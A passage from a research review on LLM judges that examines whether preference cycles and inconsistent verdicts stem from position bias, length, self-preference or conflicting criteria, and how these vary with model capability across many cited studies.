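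On questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between the index and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Wang and colleagues found correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 when they replaced the index with each of six other measures, including release date and scores on a graduate-level science test. On work tasks, the same six measures gave weaker correlations, between −0.41 and −0.63.

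Position bias remains in these counts because each pair appeared in only one random order and the cycle rate comes from the raw choices. Xu and colleagues' experiment had a similar single-order condition, and the gap in cycles between its two judges disappeared after averaging over both orders.

### Removing the models with strong position bias

Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. Some biases are very large, such as Llama-3.3-70B's 964 points on work tasks, which means odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive tasks. The researchers then dropped every model with a bias of at least 200 points, enough to favour one position about 76% of the time, and recalculated the correlations. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published correlations and the number of models.

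| | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models left after the filter | 14 | 13 |
| Correlation with the index | −0.60 (−0.86 to −0.10) | −0.25 (−0.70 to 0.35) |
| Rank correlation | −0.43 (p = 0.13) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The trend weakens on questions. The ordinary correlation is still distinguishable from zero but the rank correlation is not, so the result may depend on a few models at the extremes. The trend on work tasks is no longer detectable (p = 0.42 for the ordinary correlation), and Wang and colleagues accept that weak models with strong position bias could have inflated the original trend on these tasks.

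The filter is crude, though. In each experiment it removes four of the six least capable models, and narrowing the range of capability tends to weaken a correlation whatever causes the cycles. The interval for work tasks is also wide enough to include the filtered result for questions. The models that the filter keeps still have an average position bias of nearly 90 points, enough to make them pick the favoured position about 62% of the time when two items are equally attractive.

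The trend with capability is also partly a comparison between models that reason before choosing and models that don't. The nine models that answer without reasoning score 16 points lower on the index on average. Their position bias averages 230 points on questions and 417 on work tasks, compared with 94 and 101 for models that can reason first. All six models that the filter drops on questions are among these nine.

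### Which result to use

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered result because, they argue, intransitive choices are "incoherent either way", whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. Whether they are right depends on what the result is used for.

It is right for predicting how a model will behave when the model sees each choice once, in whatever order the options arrive. One risk the study mentions is that someone could lead a model with cyclic preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Someone who controls the order of the options could exploit position bias in the same way. Similarly, when a leaderboard calls the judge only once per comparison, a cycle does the same damage whatever caused it.

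The argument is weaker if the aim is to learn whether capable models have better-ordered preferences. A model with a perfect ranking of tasks but a strong position bias will produce cycles under this design, and asking about each pair in both orders could reveal the ranking. The study's model calls cost about $800 in total, so asking in both orders would have been affordable.

The trend in cycles, with or without the position-biased models, is not enough to settle whether weaker judges follow bias instead of quality. If weaker models have more cycles because of position bias, dropping the biased models should flatten the trend, and on work tasks it did. But this also removes the models that the claim is about.

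The study also contains evidence of a second cause, weak preferences. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have stronger preferences after subtracting position bias (a correlation of 0.51 on questions and 0.55 on work tasks). Weak preferences correspond to low sensitivity in the simple formula for judges. Low sensitivity causes cycles even without position bias, and the models ran with random sampling. This could explain why much of the trend on questions remains after the filter.

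### Averaging both orders

Wang and colleagues set out to replicate a result from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which did present each pair in both orders. *Utility Engineering* gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which event the model would prefer. Each model answered ten times in each order, and an event's preference probability was the share of the 20 answers that favoured it.

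They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each event an average value μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model's preferences are close to a single ranking if one set of values predicts most of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The values predicted 92.0% of these choices for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

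Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles separately, on randomly sampled triples. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which had a correlation of −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. They chart the individual models without listing their rates, but the text gives GPT-4o's, which works out at about 2.5%. They also write that the rate falls below 1% for the largest models, though GPT-4o's is higher despite its being one of the top scorers on MMLU. Their random program had a rate of 33%, whereas coin tosses would be expected to give 25%. The measure must therefore differ from a simple share of triples that form cycles, perhaps in how it treats ties, so the 2.5% is not comparable with the rates for judges.

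The two studies share only two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and use different items and capability measures, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that more capable models have fewer cycles in their preferences. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found is also less affected by position bias, because they combined both orders of the options.

Position bias can still affect the result, because it pushes the averages towards 0.5, where a few stray answers can decide which option wins. Suppose a model's preference for x over y adds 0.4 to its log-odds. Without position bias, 20 answers would favour x 75% of the time, favour y 13% and tie 12%. With a position effect of 3, they would favour x only about 40% of the time, favour y 15% and tie 44%. Some of the extra cycles in weaker models could arise this way.

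Mazeika and colleagues interpret choices that flip when the options are swapped as a sign of indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked the first option in both orders. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that the model has learned to express indifference by picking the same letter every time. They support this by showing that, for many models, the fitted values predict choices much better when both orders are averaged.

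The example fits an ordinary position bias just as well. In the simple formula for judges, position decides the verdict whenever the difference between two items is small enough, without any learned strategy. Under both interpretations, a flip can hide a real but weak preference. If flips express indifference, though, a judge that flips on a good answer and a bad one doesn't distinguish between them, whereas with position bias it may detect the difference even though position decides the verdict.

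### Rankings that turn over with the order

A ranking can also be an effect of presentation order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models rank seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. They described someone violating each principle in one sentence and asked the model which of two violations was worse. They used six blocks of these descriptions, from more to less severe. Five models judged all 21 pairs in every block, first in one order and then with every pair reversed, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers switched reasoning off and read the preference probabilities from the first token.

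The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. This is far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 choices fit one. But the model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only eight sets. A mixture of several rankings, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses to explain cycles, fitted only 13 sets.

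Reversing the pairs changed whether the choices fitted a ranking in eight of the 30 combinations of model and block. It changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of the 30 (87%). A swap between two neighbouring principles counts the same as a complete reversal in this second figure. The last column below, calculated from the published rankings, shows how many of the 21 preferences changed direction in the blocks where a model's choices fitted a ranking in both orders.

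| Model | Sets that fit a ranking (of 12) | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Preferences reversed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 2 | 18 to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 2 | 17 to 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced nearly the same ranking in both orders. The other three models nearly reversed their rankings, which means they picked the same position in both orders for most pairs. Their choices still passed the transitivity test each time, like those of the invented judge that always picks the first answer from pairs in list order. Ten of the 36 successes come from these five blocks, so those ten are poor evidence that the models were ranking moral principles.

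Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all blocks and both orders. Four of the five models then had a ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. The researchers call this an artifact of averaging and report that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets, although GPT-5.2's matches its ranking in the fourth block. Averaging can create a ranking that no single set contains, but averaging over orders also cancels position bias, so it may have exposed weak preferences that the bias had hidden, as seems to have happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two effects can't be separated because the study averaged over blocks and orders at once. The agreement between the four models doesn't show which effect produced the rankings either, because people rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block.

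GPT-5.2 did best or tied for best on every test, which fits the claim that stronger models are more consistent. The study can't support the claim much further because it covers only five models, each from a different company, and has no separate measure of capability.

### From preferences to verdicts

The effect of position is the finding that applies most directly to judging. The prompts have nearly the same form as a judge's, with two options and a forced choice, and in either setting, showing each pair in a single random order can turn weak preferences into cycles. A trend measured with one order per pair cannot show how much of the difference between strong and weak judges would remain if each pair were also shown in the reverse order.

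The link between capability and decisiveness is harder to transfer to judges. A more capable model may have stronger preferences between tasks, but these preferences have no correct answer. A more capable judge can also be better at detecting errors in an answer, which would bring its verdicts closer to the true order and make them more transitive. Preference studies cannot measure this effect, so they could understate the advantage of strong judges. They could also overstate it, because judges often compare answers that are much more alike than, for example, the coffee mug and new fundamental particle in *Utility Engineering*.

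These studies also cannot test whether weaker models follow surface features. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that models prefer to answer well-written questions. That preference is not an error, whereas a judge that favoured polished writing over a correct answer would be biased.

A low cycle rate is also limited evidence that a model's choices are sound. The models tested in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) rarely produced cycles in financial choices, but adding an option clearly worse than one of the others routinely changed the odds of choosing one original option over another. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 model configurations on series of seven graded items. A statistical test detected an ordered trend in 77.2% of cases, but preferences strictly followed the grades in only 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the best result, 80.1%,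 and was 98.2% accurate when it compared the graded items directly with one another.

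## Whether weaker judges rely more on position and length

Testing whether a judge follows surface features instead of quality requires pairs of answers where something other than the judge determines which is better. A model's choices between tasks or events have no correct answer, so they cannot show this. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in LLM judges: favoring answers in one position, longer answers and the judge's own writing. Later studies test whether these biases weaken as judges get stronger. Some give strong and weak judges the same pairs and change something irrelevant to quality. Others give one judge both close and clear-cut pairs and check whether position and length matter more on the close ones.

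We can't tell from a high flip rate alone whether a weaker judge relies more on position, because the flip rate depends on the ratio of position bias to quality sensitivity (β/α in the simple formula for judges).

### Small judges and misleading answers

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares eight judges on the same tests. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The bias tests used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction better. In its adversarial items, the worse answer looks better, for example because it has a more engaging tone.

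Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Yang and colleagues also padded answers with a fixed, harmless string. On their measure of verbosity bias, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.547 and the MiniMax models about 0.13. The paper gives no formula for this measure. If it is the share of verdicts that padding changed, the MiniMax models are much less biased. If it is how often the padded answer won, the smallest Qwen3 model had almost no preference and the MiniMax models strongly preferred answers without padding.

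LLMBar can also help distinguish a judge that guesses from one that follows appearances. A judge that picks at random or always picks the same position gets about 50% of the pairs right. A judge can score reliably below 50% only if it favors something that the worse answers have more of. Qwen3-1.7B got 46.3% of the pairs right, but the 95% interval runs from 41.6% to 51.1%, so it could have been guessing.

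The result is clearer for an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. The model was right on 44.5% of the 456 pairs in the Chat Hard category, which consists mostly of LLMBar items. Even if each pair counts as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 49%. On ordinary chat pairs, where the answer that looks better usually is better, the model was right 64.0% of the time. When it reasoned before its verdict, its accuracy rose to 83.0% on ordinary pairs but only to 46.6% on Chat Hard. This is close to what the bias claim predicts, which is that a weak judge does well when appearance and quality agree and fails when they conflict.

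The results from Yang and colleagues show a similar contrast. On PandaLM, a broader set of pairs with human labels, Qwen3-1.7B was right 77.9% of the time and Qwen3-32B 76.9%. On LLMBar, their scores were 46.3% and 67.8%. The smaller model's disadvantage appeared where the benchmark's designers had made the worse answer attractive. (Human annotators may also favour attractive answers, which would make PandaLM easier for a judge that does the same.)

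Most of the improvement on LLMBar came from the first increase in size, from 46.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% at 4 billion. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests of accuracy, each comparing a model with the next size or release. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters remained significant, on LLMBar and on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a detectable difference, and the newest model, M2.7, had the highest flip rate of the four, at 14.7%. The results are therefore better evidence that very small judges differ from the rest than that bias declines steadily with strength.

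### Why accurate judges flip less

Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this is arithmetic. If a judge's preferred answer changes with the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair contributes half a correct verdict on average. With a flip rate of F and an accuracy of c on the pairs that do not flip,

accuracy = (1 − F) × c + F/2

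A judge that flips on 32% of pairs can therefore be right at most 84% of the time, and one that flips on 12% can be right at most 94% of the time. Suppose several judges are each right on 90% of the pairs they don't flip on. Their accuracy and flip rates would have a correlation of exactly −1, even though none of them is better than the others at recognising quality when its verdict is stable.

By the same formula, flips do not explain Qwen3-1.7B's low accuracy. It flipped on 32.0% of pairs and had an accuracy of 46.3%, so it was right on only about 45% of the stable pairs, where it gave the same verdict in both orders. If it had flipped less often but been just as inaccurate on stable pairs, its overall accuracy would have been slightly lower. Something other than position must have lowered its accuracy on those pairs. Misleading surface features are the obvious candidate, but poor understanding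 of the instructions could have the same effect.

The correlation also comes from only two model families. The four MiniMax releases have similar flip rates, so the eight points provide less information than points from eight unrelated judges would.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tries to separate bias from error by measuring bias only on verdicts that were correct before the prompt was changed. This partly works but can exaggerate a weak judge's bias. A judge that guesses at random on every call gets half of its verdicts right by luck, and half of those will change on a second call even if the change to the prompt has no effect.

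Yang and colleagues also tested whether judges' errors were random. They made the sampling more random, drew several verdicts from the same judge on each pair, and measured how strongly its errors repeated. On a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (the same errors every time), the Qwen3 models scored between 0.944 and 0.972 on LLMBar and the MiniMax models between 0.664 and 0.706. Taking a majority of five verdicts raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is evidence that weak judges make systematic errors, as they would if they followed bias, and are not simply noisier. However, repeated verdicts cannot identify which feature of the prompt or the answers causes the errors.

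### One model with and without thinking

Models of different sizes or from different companies also differ in training, which can affect comparisons between them. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before the verdict ("thinking") or answer directly, so Jayarao and colleagues could change a judge's performance without changing its weights. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B. They measured accuracy on the full RewardBench and consistency across orders on a sample of 1,000 pairs.

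| Category | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, thinking | Same verdict in both orders, direct | Same verdict in both orders, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

With thinking, the judge's order consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, averaged over the categories. It did not change on ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time, and rose most on reasoning problems, where accuracy also rose most. When Jayarao and colleagues then had another model lengthen the wrong answers, the judge's verdicts were consistent 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it.

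The formula for accuracy helps separate the two effects of thinking on Chat Hard. With thinking, accuracy on pairs with stable verdicts rose from 64% to 86%, though these figures are approximate because the two measurements used different samples. A weaker position bias would mostly turn flips into stable verdicts, without making the already stable ones much more accurate. Thinking therefore also seems to have made the judge give quality more weight relative to other surface features. This is good evidence that better judging and less bias go together within one small model, although some of the flips may have been noise, since Jayarao and colleagues used random sampling in both modes.

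The benefit does not extend to every task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran Qwen3-32B with and without thinking on texts of several thousand words or more. On pairs of creative writing, the model flipped its verdict 21.3% of the time with thinking and 16.0% without. On pairs of medical reviews, the rates were 37.8% and 21.1%. The medical set has only about 90 pairs, but the difference there is larger than chance would usually produce.

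### GPT-3.5 Turbo against judges from 2026

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compares GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five judges from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers sent each original prompt twice to measure how often the verdict changed without an edit. They subtracted this rate from the rate of change after an edit, which largely removes random variation, and called the difference the excess.

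The newer judges have far less position bias. For swapped answers, the excess was at most 6 percentage points for them, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. Random variation doesn't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias, because the model gave the same verdict on about 96% of repeated prompts in this test.

But GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices did depend on quality. In one set of 533 maths and science questions, both answers reached the correct result, but one was meant to be less clear and coherent. The better answer came first in half of the items. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% for the newer judges. On a mixed set of user questions, where the two answers could be equally good, it was right only 56% of the time, compared with 72% to 80% for the newer judges. Xu and colleagues attributed GPT-3.5 Turbo's inconsistency to an inability to distinguish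 the quality of the outputs. That may be true when the answers are similar in quality, but the 86% success rate is evidence against a general inability.

Length still affects stronger judges' verdicts, but in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, as the bias claim suggests, while all five 2026 judges showed a clear bias against the better answer when it was padded. A benchmark that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because a judge that marks down padding would look accurate.

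*Reliability without Validity* (2026) supports the trend in position bias with a larger panel. It had 21 judges compare each pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first position was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B, and it was generally smaller for reasoning and frontier models. This measures only a judge's overall preference for one position. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders on 10% of pairs and the second in both orders on another 10%, it scores zero even though its verdict changes with the order on 20% of pairs. In Sage, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed with the order on a quarter of the hard pairs, although it may have almost no overall preference for either position.

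### Close pairs and clear ones

If position affects a judge's verdict mainly when it cannot tell the answers apart, the same judge should flip more often on close pairs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Shi and colleagues as finding that position bias is greatest when the quality gap is small. In tests by Feng and colleagues, all 13 judges were also less consistent on the hard tier than on the easy one.

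If researchers measure the quality gap between two answers by the judge's own win rates, they create part of the link between small gaps and flipped verdicts. When a judge changes its pick after the answers swap positions, each answer gets one win, which moves the win rate toward 50% and makes the answers look close in quality. Measuring the gap independently of the judge avoids this.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on how close the pair is. They conclude that neither reliably shows how well a judge can reproduce a human ranking, because the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for the ranking. By this argument, a judge can look bad just because its test has many close pairs. Two judges' flip rates are comparable only if both judged the same pairs.

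A judge's confidence can also help identify close calls. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also tested eight typed decision models, most of them language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option instead of text. Across most of the bias tests, 30% of these models' verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The models and the newer LLM judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so whether a verdict changes depends heavily on the pair, as well as on the judge.

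Two kinds of edit were exceptions to this pattern. Even confident verdicts changed when the researchers rewrote an answer in an emotional tone or added an invented citation to the better answer. These cues must therefore do more than break ties when a judge is unsure about quality. But the edits may also have changed quality, since an emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear, and readers have good reason to distrust a fake citation.

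### Summaries of equal length

Zarei and colleagues examined close pairs in more detail. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs on which the judge picked a winner. The models then revised each draft until a word counter showed that its length was within 10% of a target. After revision, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

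Judges may have preferred the longer first drafts partly because they contained more information. GLM-4.5-Air's median first draft was only 23% of the target length, while GPT-OSS-120b's was 93%. A judge that prefers the fuller of two such summaries may be judging quality correctly. The revision changed the drafts' content as well as their length, so the fall from 74% to 57% is the most that length alone could explain. After the revision, individual judges' rates ranged from 54.7% to 59.1%, so the weakest judges were hardly more drawn to length than the strongest.

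Position had a much larger effect on the revised summaries. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge flipped, with the article before or after the two summaries. The last column shows how often a judge changed its verdict when given the same prompt again, measured on 50 of the articles with the summaries first.

| Judge | Flips, article first | Flips, summaries first | Changes on an identical repeat |
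|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% | 14.9% |

In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52.3% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1.0%. With the article last, it picked the second summary in both orders on 25.5% of pairs and the first on 7.2%. The layout also changes which judge looks most biased. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped almost twice as often as GPT-4o-mini when the article came first, but less often when it came last. A flip rate therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, and a ranking of judges from one layout may not hold in another.

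The last column helps separate position bias from random variation, which flip rates combine. If a judge had no position bias, its verdicts in the two orders would disagree about as often as its verdicts on identical prompts. For GPT-OSS-120b, the reasoning model, random variation alone would produce disagreement on about 15% of pairs, more than half of its 23.7% flip rate with the summaries first. Its flips in that layout were split almost evenly between the two positions. For GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, random variation accounts for less than two percentage points of its 46% flip rate, and most of its flips favoured the second summary. GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency is therefore mostly bias, while much of GPT-OSS-120b's is noise. This supports the claim that weaker judges are more biased, but only for these two judges. GPT-5-mini is noisy and has a strong position bias as well.

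### Is position a fallback?

Zarei and colleagues interpret position bias as a fallback. They argue that the summaries are so alike that a judge forced to choose finds little difference in quality and chooses by position instead. A constant bonus for one position would produce the same behaviour without a fallback.

If judges flip because they cannot tell two summaries apart, flipped pairs should be more alike than stable ones. A check by Zarei and colleagues gives this explanation less direct support than one might expect. They measured similarity with text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for stable ones, a negligible difference. A second measure, based on sentence structure, gave 0.375 for flipped pairs and 0.371 for stable ones.

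They respond that nearly all the pairs are close, so the flips don't come from a particularly difficult subset. This is reasonable, but without clear-cut pairs for comparison, they can't properly test the fallback explanation. They also measured flips only on the revised summaries, so it's unknown whether position mattered less when the lengths still differed. In any case, text similarity is a poor measure of the quality gap, because two summaries can be almost identical except that one gets the main finding wrong.

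In the three combinations with the highest flip rates (DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini with the summaries first), flipped pairs were more similar than stable ones by 0.017 to 0.020. In the other five, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.007. Pairs that the judges called equal in both orders were more similar than decided pairs by 0.028. So there is some sign that judges fall back on position when pairs are similar, at least where position bias was strongest, though nobody had planned to test these three combinations separately.

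Offering an "Equal" option is a better test of whether a judge chooses by position only when it finds no difference between the summaries. Such a judge should choose "Equal" in those cases, and its flips should fall. Flips fell in seven of the eight combinations. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's rate dropped from 27.1% to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, and its flips rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Either it did not detect that the summaries were close, or detecting this did not change its choice. Its use of position looks more like a strong bias than a way to decide between summaries it finds equal.

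At most 1.7% of triples with stable verdicts form cycles. This is consistent with position causing much of these judges' inconsistency, although the stable pairs also tend to be easier.

### Capable judges with strong position bias

DeepSeek-V3.1 is a far larger and more capable model than GPT-4o-mini, so its 53.2% flip rate is some evidence against the claim that position bias fades with strength. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical method that estimates position bias by comparing a judge's verdicts in the two orders. The paper applies it to three judges of news summaries, with sampling randomness set to a minimum.

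Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs when the order of the summaries was swapped. It picked the second summary in both orders on 794 of these pairs, and the first in both orders on only one. GPT-4o-mini, an older and generally weaker model, was inconsistent on 329 pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 142. Based on the fitted estimates, and excluding ties, Haiku 4.5 would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 55%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5, was among the 2026 judges with a position excess of at most 6 points. The two studies used different answers and prompts, so the improvement may not all come from the newer model.

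Low position bias on one task may not carry over to another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none on summaries, but it flipped on 62.0% of creative-writing pairs in tests by Chen and colleagues. The table gives the flip rates and accuracy they measured for eight judges on two sets of long texts.

| Judge | Flips, creative writing | Accuracy, creative writing | Flips, medical reviews | Accuracy, medical reviews |
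|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 23.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 16.0% | 61.6% | 21.1% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 33.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 21.3% | 63.9% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.8% | 38.9% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 56.1% |

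GPT-5.2 flipped more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B without thinking on both sets, although it is generally a much stronger model. Accuracy on the task itself predicts flip rate somewhat better than general strength does. Calculated from the table, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate is about −0.6 on both sets, much weaker than the −0.957 on LLMBar. None of these judges was very accurate, and on the medical reviews most did little better than guessing. The fallback explanation therefore remains possible, since even a generally capable model may follow position when it can't judge the particular texts it is given.

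Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash show that a judge's consistency can be a poor guide to its accuracy. For creative writing, the earlier formula implies that Kimi was right on about 57% of the pairs where its verdict was stable, and DeepSeek on about 72%, assuming that ties and failed responses were rare. DeepSeek was better at identifying the text people preferred, but its strong position bias hid this.

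### Biases that do not fade with strength

Newer judges are less affected by position, but they are not less biased overall. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the excess averaged over the tests was 14.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o, and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the five judges from 2026. Those five reacted less to position than GPT-4o did, but no less to emotional tone and citations. The exact ranking isn't very informative because the average depends on which tests are included, but the results don't fit the idea that all biases simply decline as judges get stronger.

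Large judges also relied on style in an earlier study of mathematics. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked models to decide whether both, neither, only the first or only the second of two solutions was correct. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from style alone, for example from sequences of parts of speech. Random guessing among the four verdicts would get 25% right. But style can correlate with correctness, so this result does not show that the judges ignored the mathematics.

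Stephan and colleagues also looked at problems that one model had solved and the other had not. When the correct solution came from the model that was weaker overall, the accuracy of large judges was often below 20%. The judges seem to have preferred the way the stronger model wrote, even when its answer was wrong. They had between 14 and 72 billion parameters, so this bias is not confined to very small models.

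Self-preference shows even less sign of shrinking as judges get stronger. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured it in 20 models on a scale where zero means no bias. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the answers of others, and three were too close to zero to tell. The large models LongCat-Flash-Chat (0.307) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.229) were at opposite extremes, while the small Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001. *UDA* (2025) states that larger and more capable models often favour their own answers more strongly, but as background, not as a result of its own experiments. Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, their only judge that had also written summaries. It rated its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' average.

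A judge's preference for its own answers can distort a leaderboard, but it does not cause cycles by itself, and neither does a constant preference for longer answers. Position bias could therefore make weaker judges less transitive even if stronger judges were just as biased in other ways.

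## Cycles that remain when order effects are controlled

A judge with no position bias can still produce cycles, because it may weigh several criteria against one another or apply different standards on different calls. Swapping the order of the answers removes neither problem, so if either is common, position bias cannot fully explain non-transitive verdicts.

### Conflicting criteria

Suppose a judge rates answers on three criteria and prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of them.

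| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. The judge produces this cycle every time, whichever answer comes first, because it picks the answer that wins on more criteria and ignores the size of the differences. If it added up the ratings, all three answers would tie at 6. Adding them with any other fixed weights would also give a ranking, perhaps with ties.

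Two criteria are enough to produce a cycle if the judge ignores small differences in one of them. Suppose it picks the more accurate answer, but picks the clearer one when the accuracy scores are only one point apart. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy and 1, 2 and 3 for clarity, it prefers B to A and C to B because they are clearer, but A to C because A is more accurate. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, suggested that people use a similar rule to choose between gambles, and reported predictable violations of transitivity under specific experimental conditions.

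Whether people have intransitive preferences is disputed. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals is lacking. They argued that the choices fit preferences that are transitive at any one moment but vary over time.

### Switching between standards

Preferences that vary in this way can still produce cycles, as in Condorcet's paradox, with a judge's repeated calls in place of voters. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) connected the paradox to the choices of individuals. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proved that majority voting among people with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. So researchers who know only which answer won each pair more often cannot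 rule out that the judge was switching between rankings.

Win rates can rule out switching between rankings as the explanation for a cycle. In a cycle, the judge prefers A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no single ranking agrees with more than two of these preferences. If a judge draws one ranking for each call, the three win rates therefore add up to at most 200%. In the strongest evenly balanced cycle, each answer beats the next in two thirds of calls. The judge that counts criteria reaches 100% on all three pairs, so switching could not explain its cycle.

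Wasson and colleagues applied this limit, and the further ones that seven items require, to models' choices between moral violations. A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of 60 sets of choices, compared with 36 for a single ranking. But they tested each presentation order separately, and position bias can also push win rates past the limits. When they averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six blocks, four of the five models fitted a mixture. This is weak evidence for switching, because averaging can create such a fit but never removes one.

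### Repeated choices by seven models

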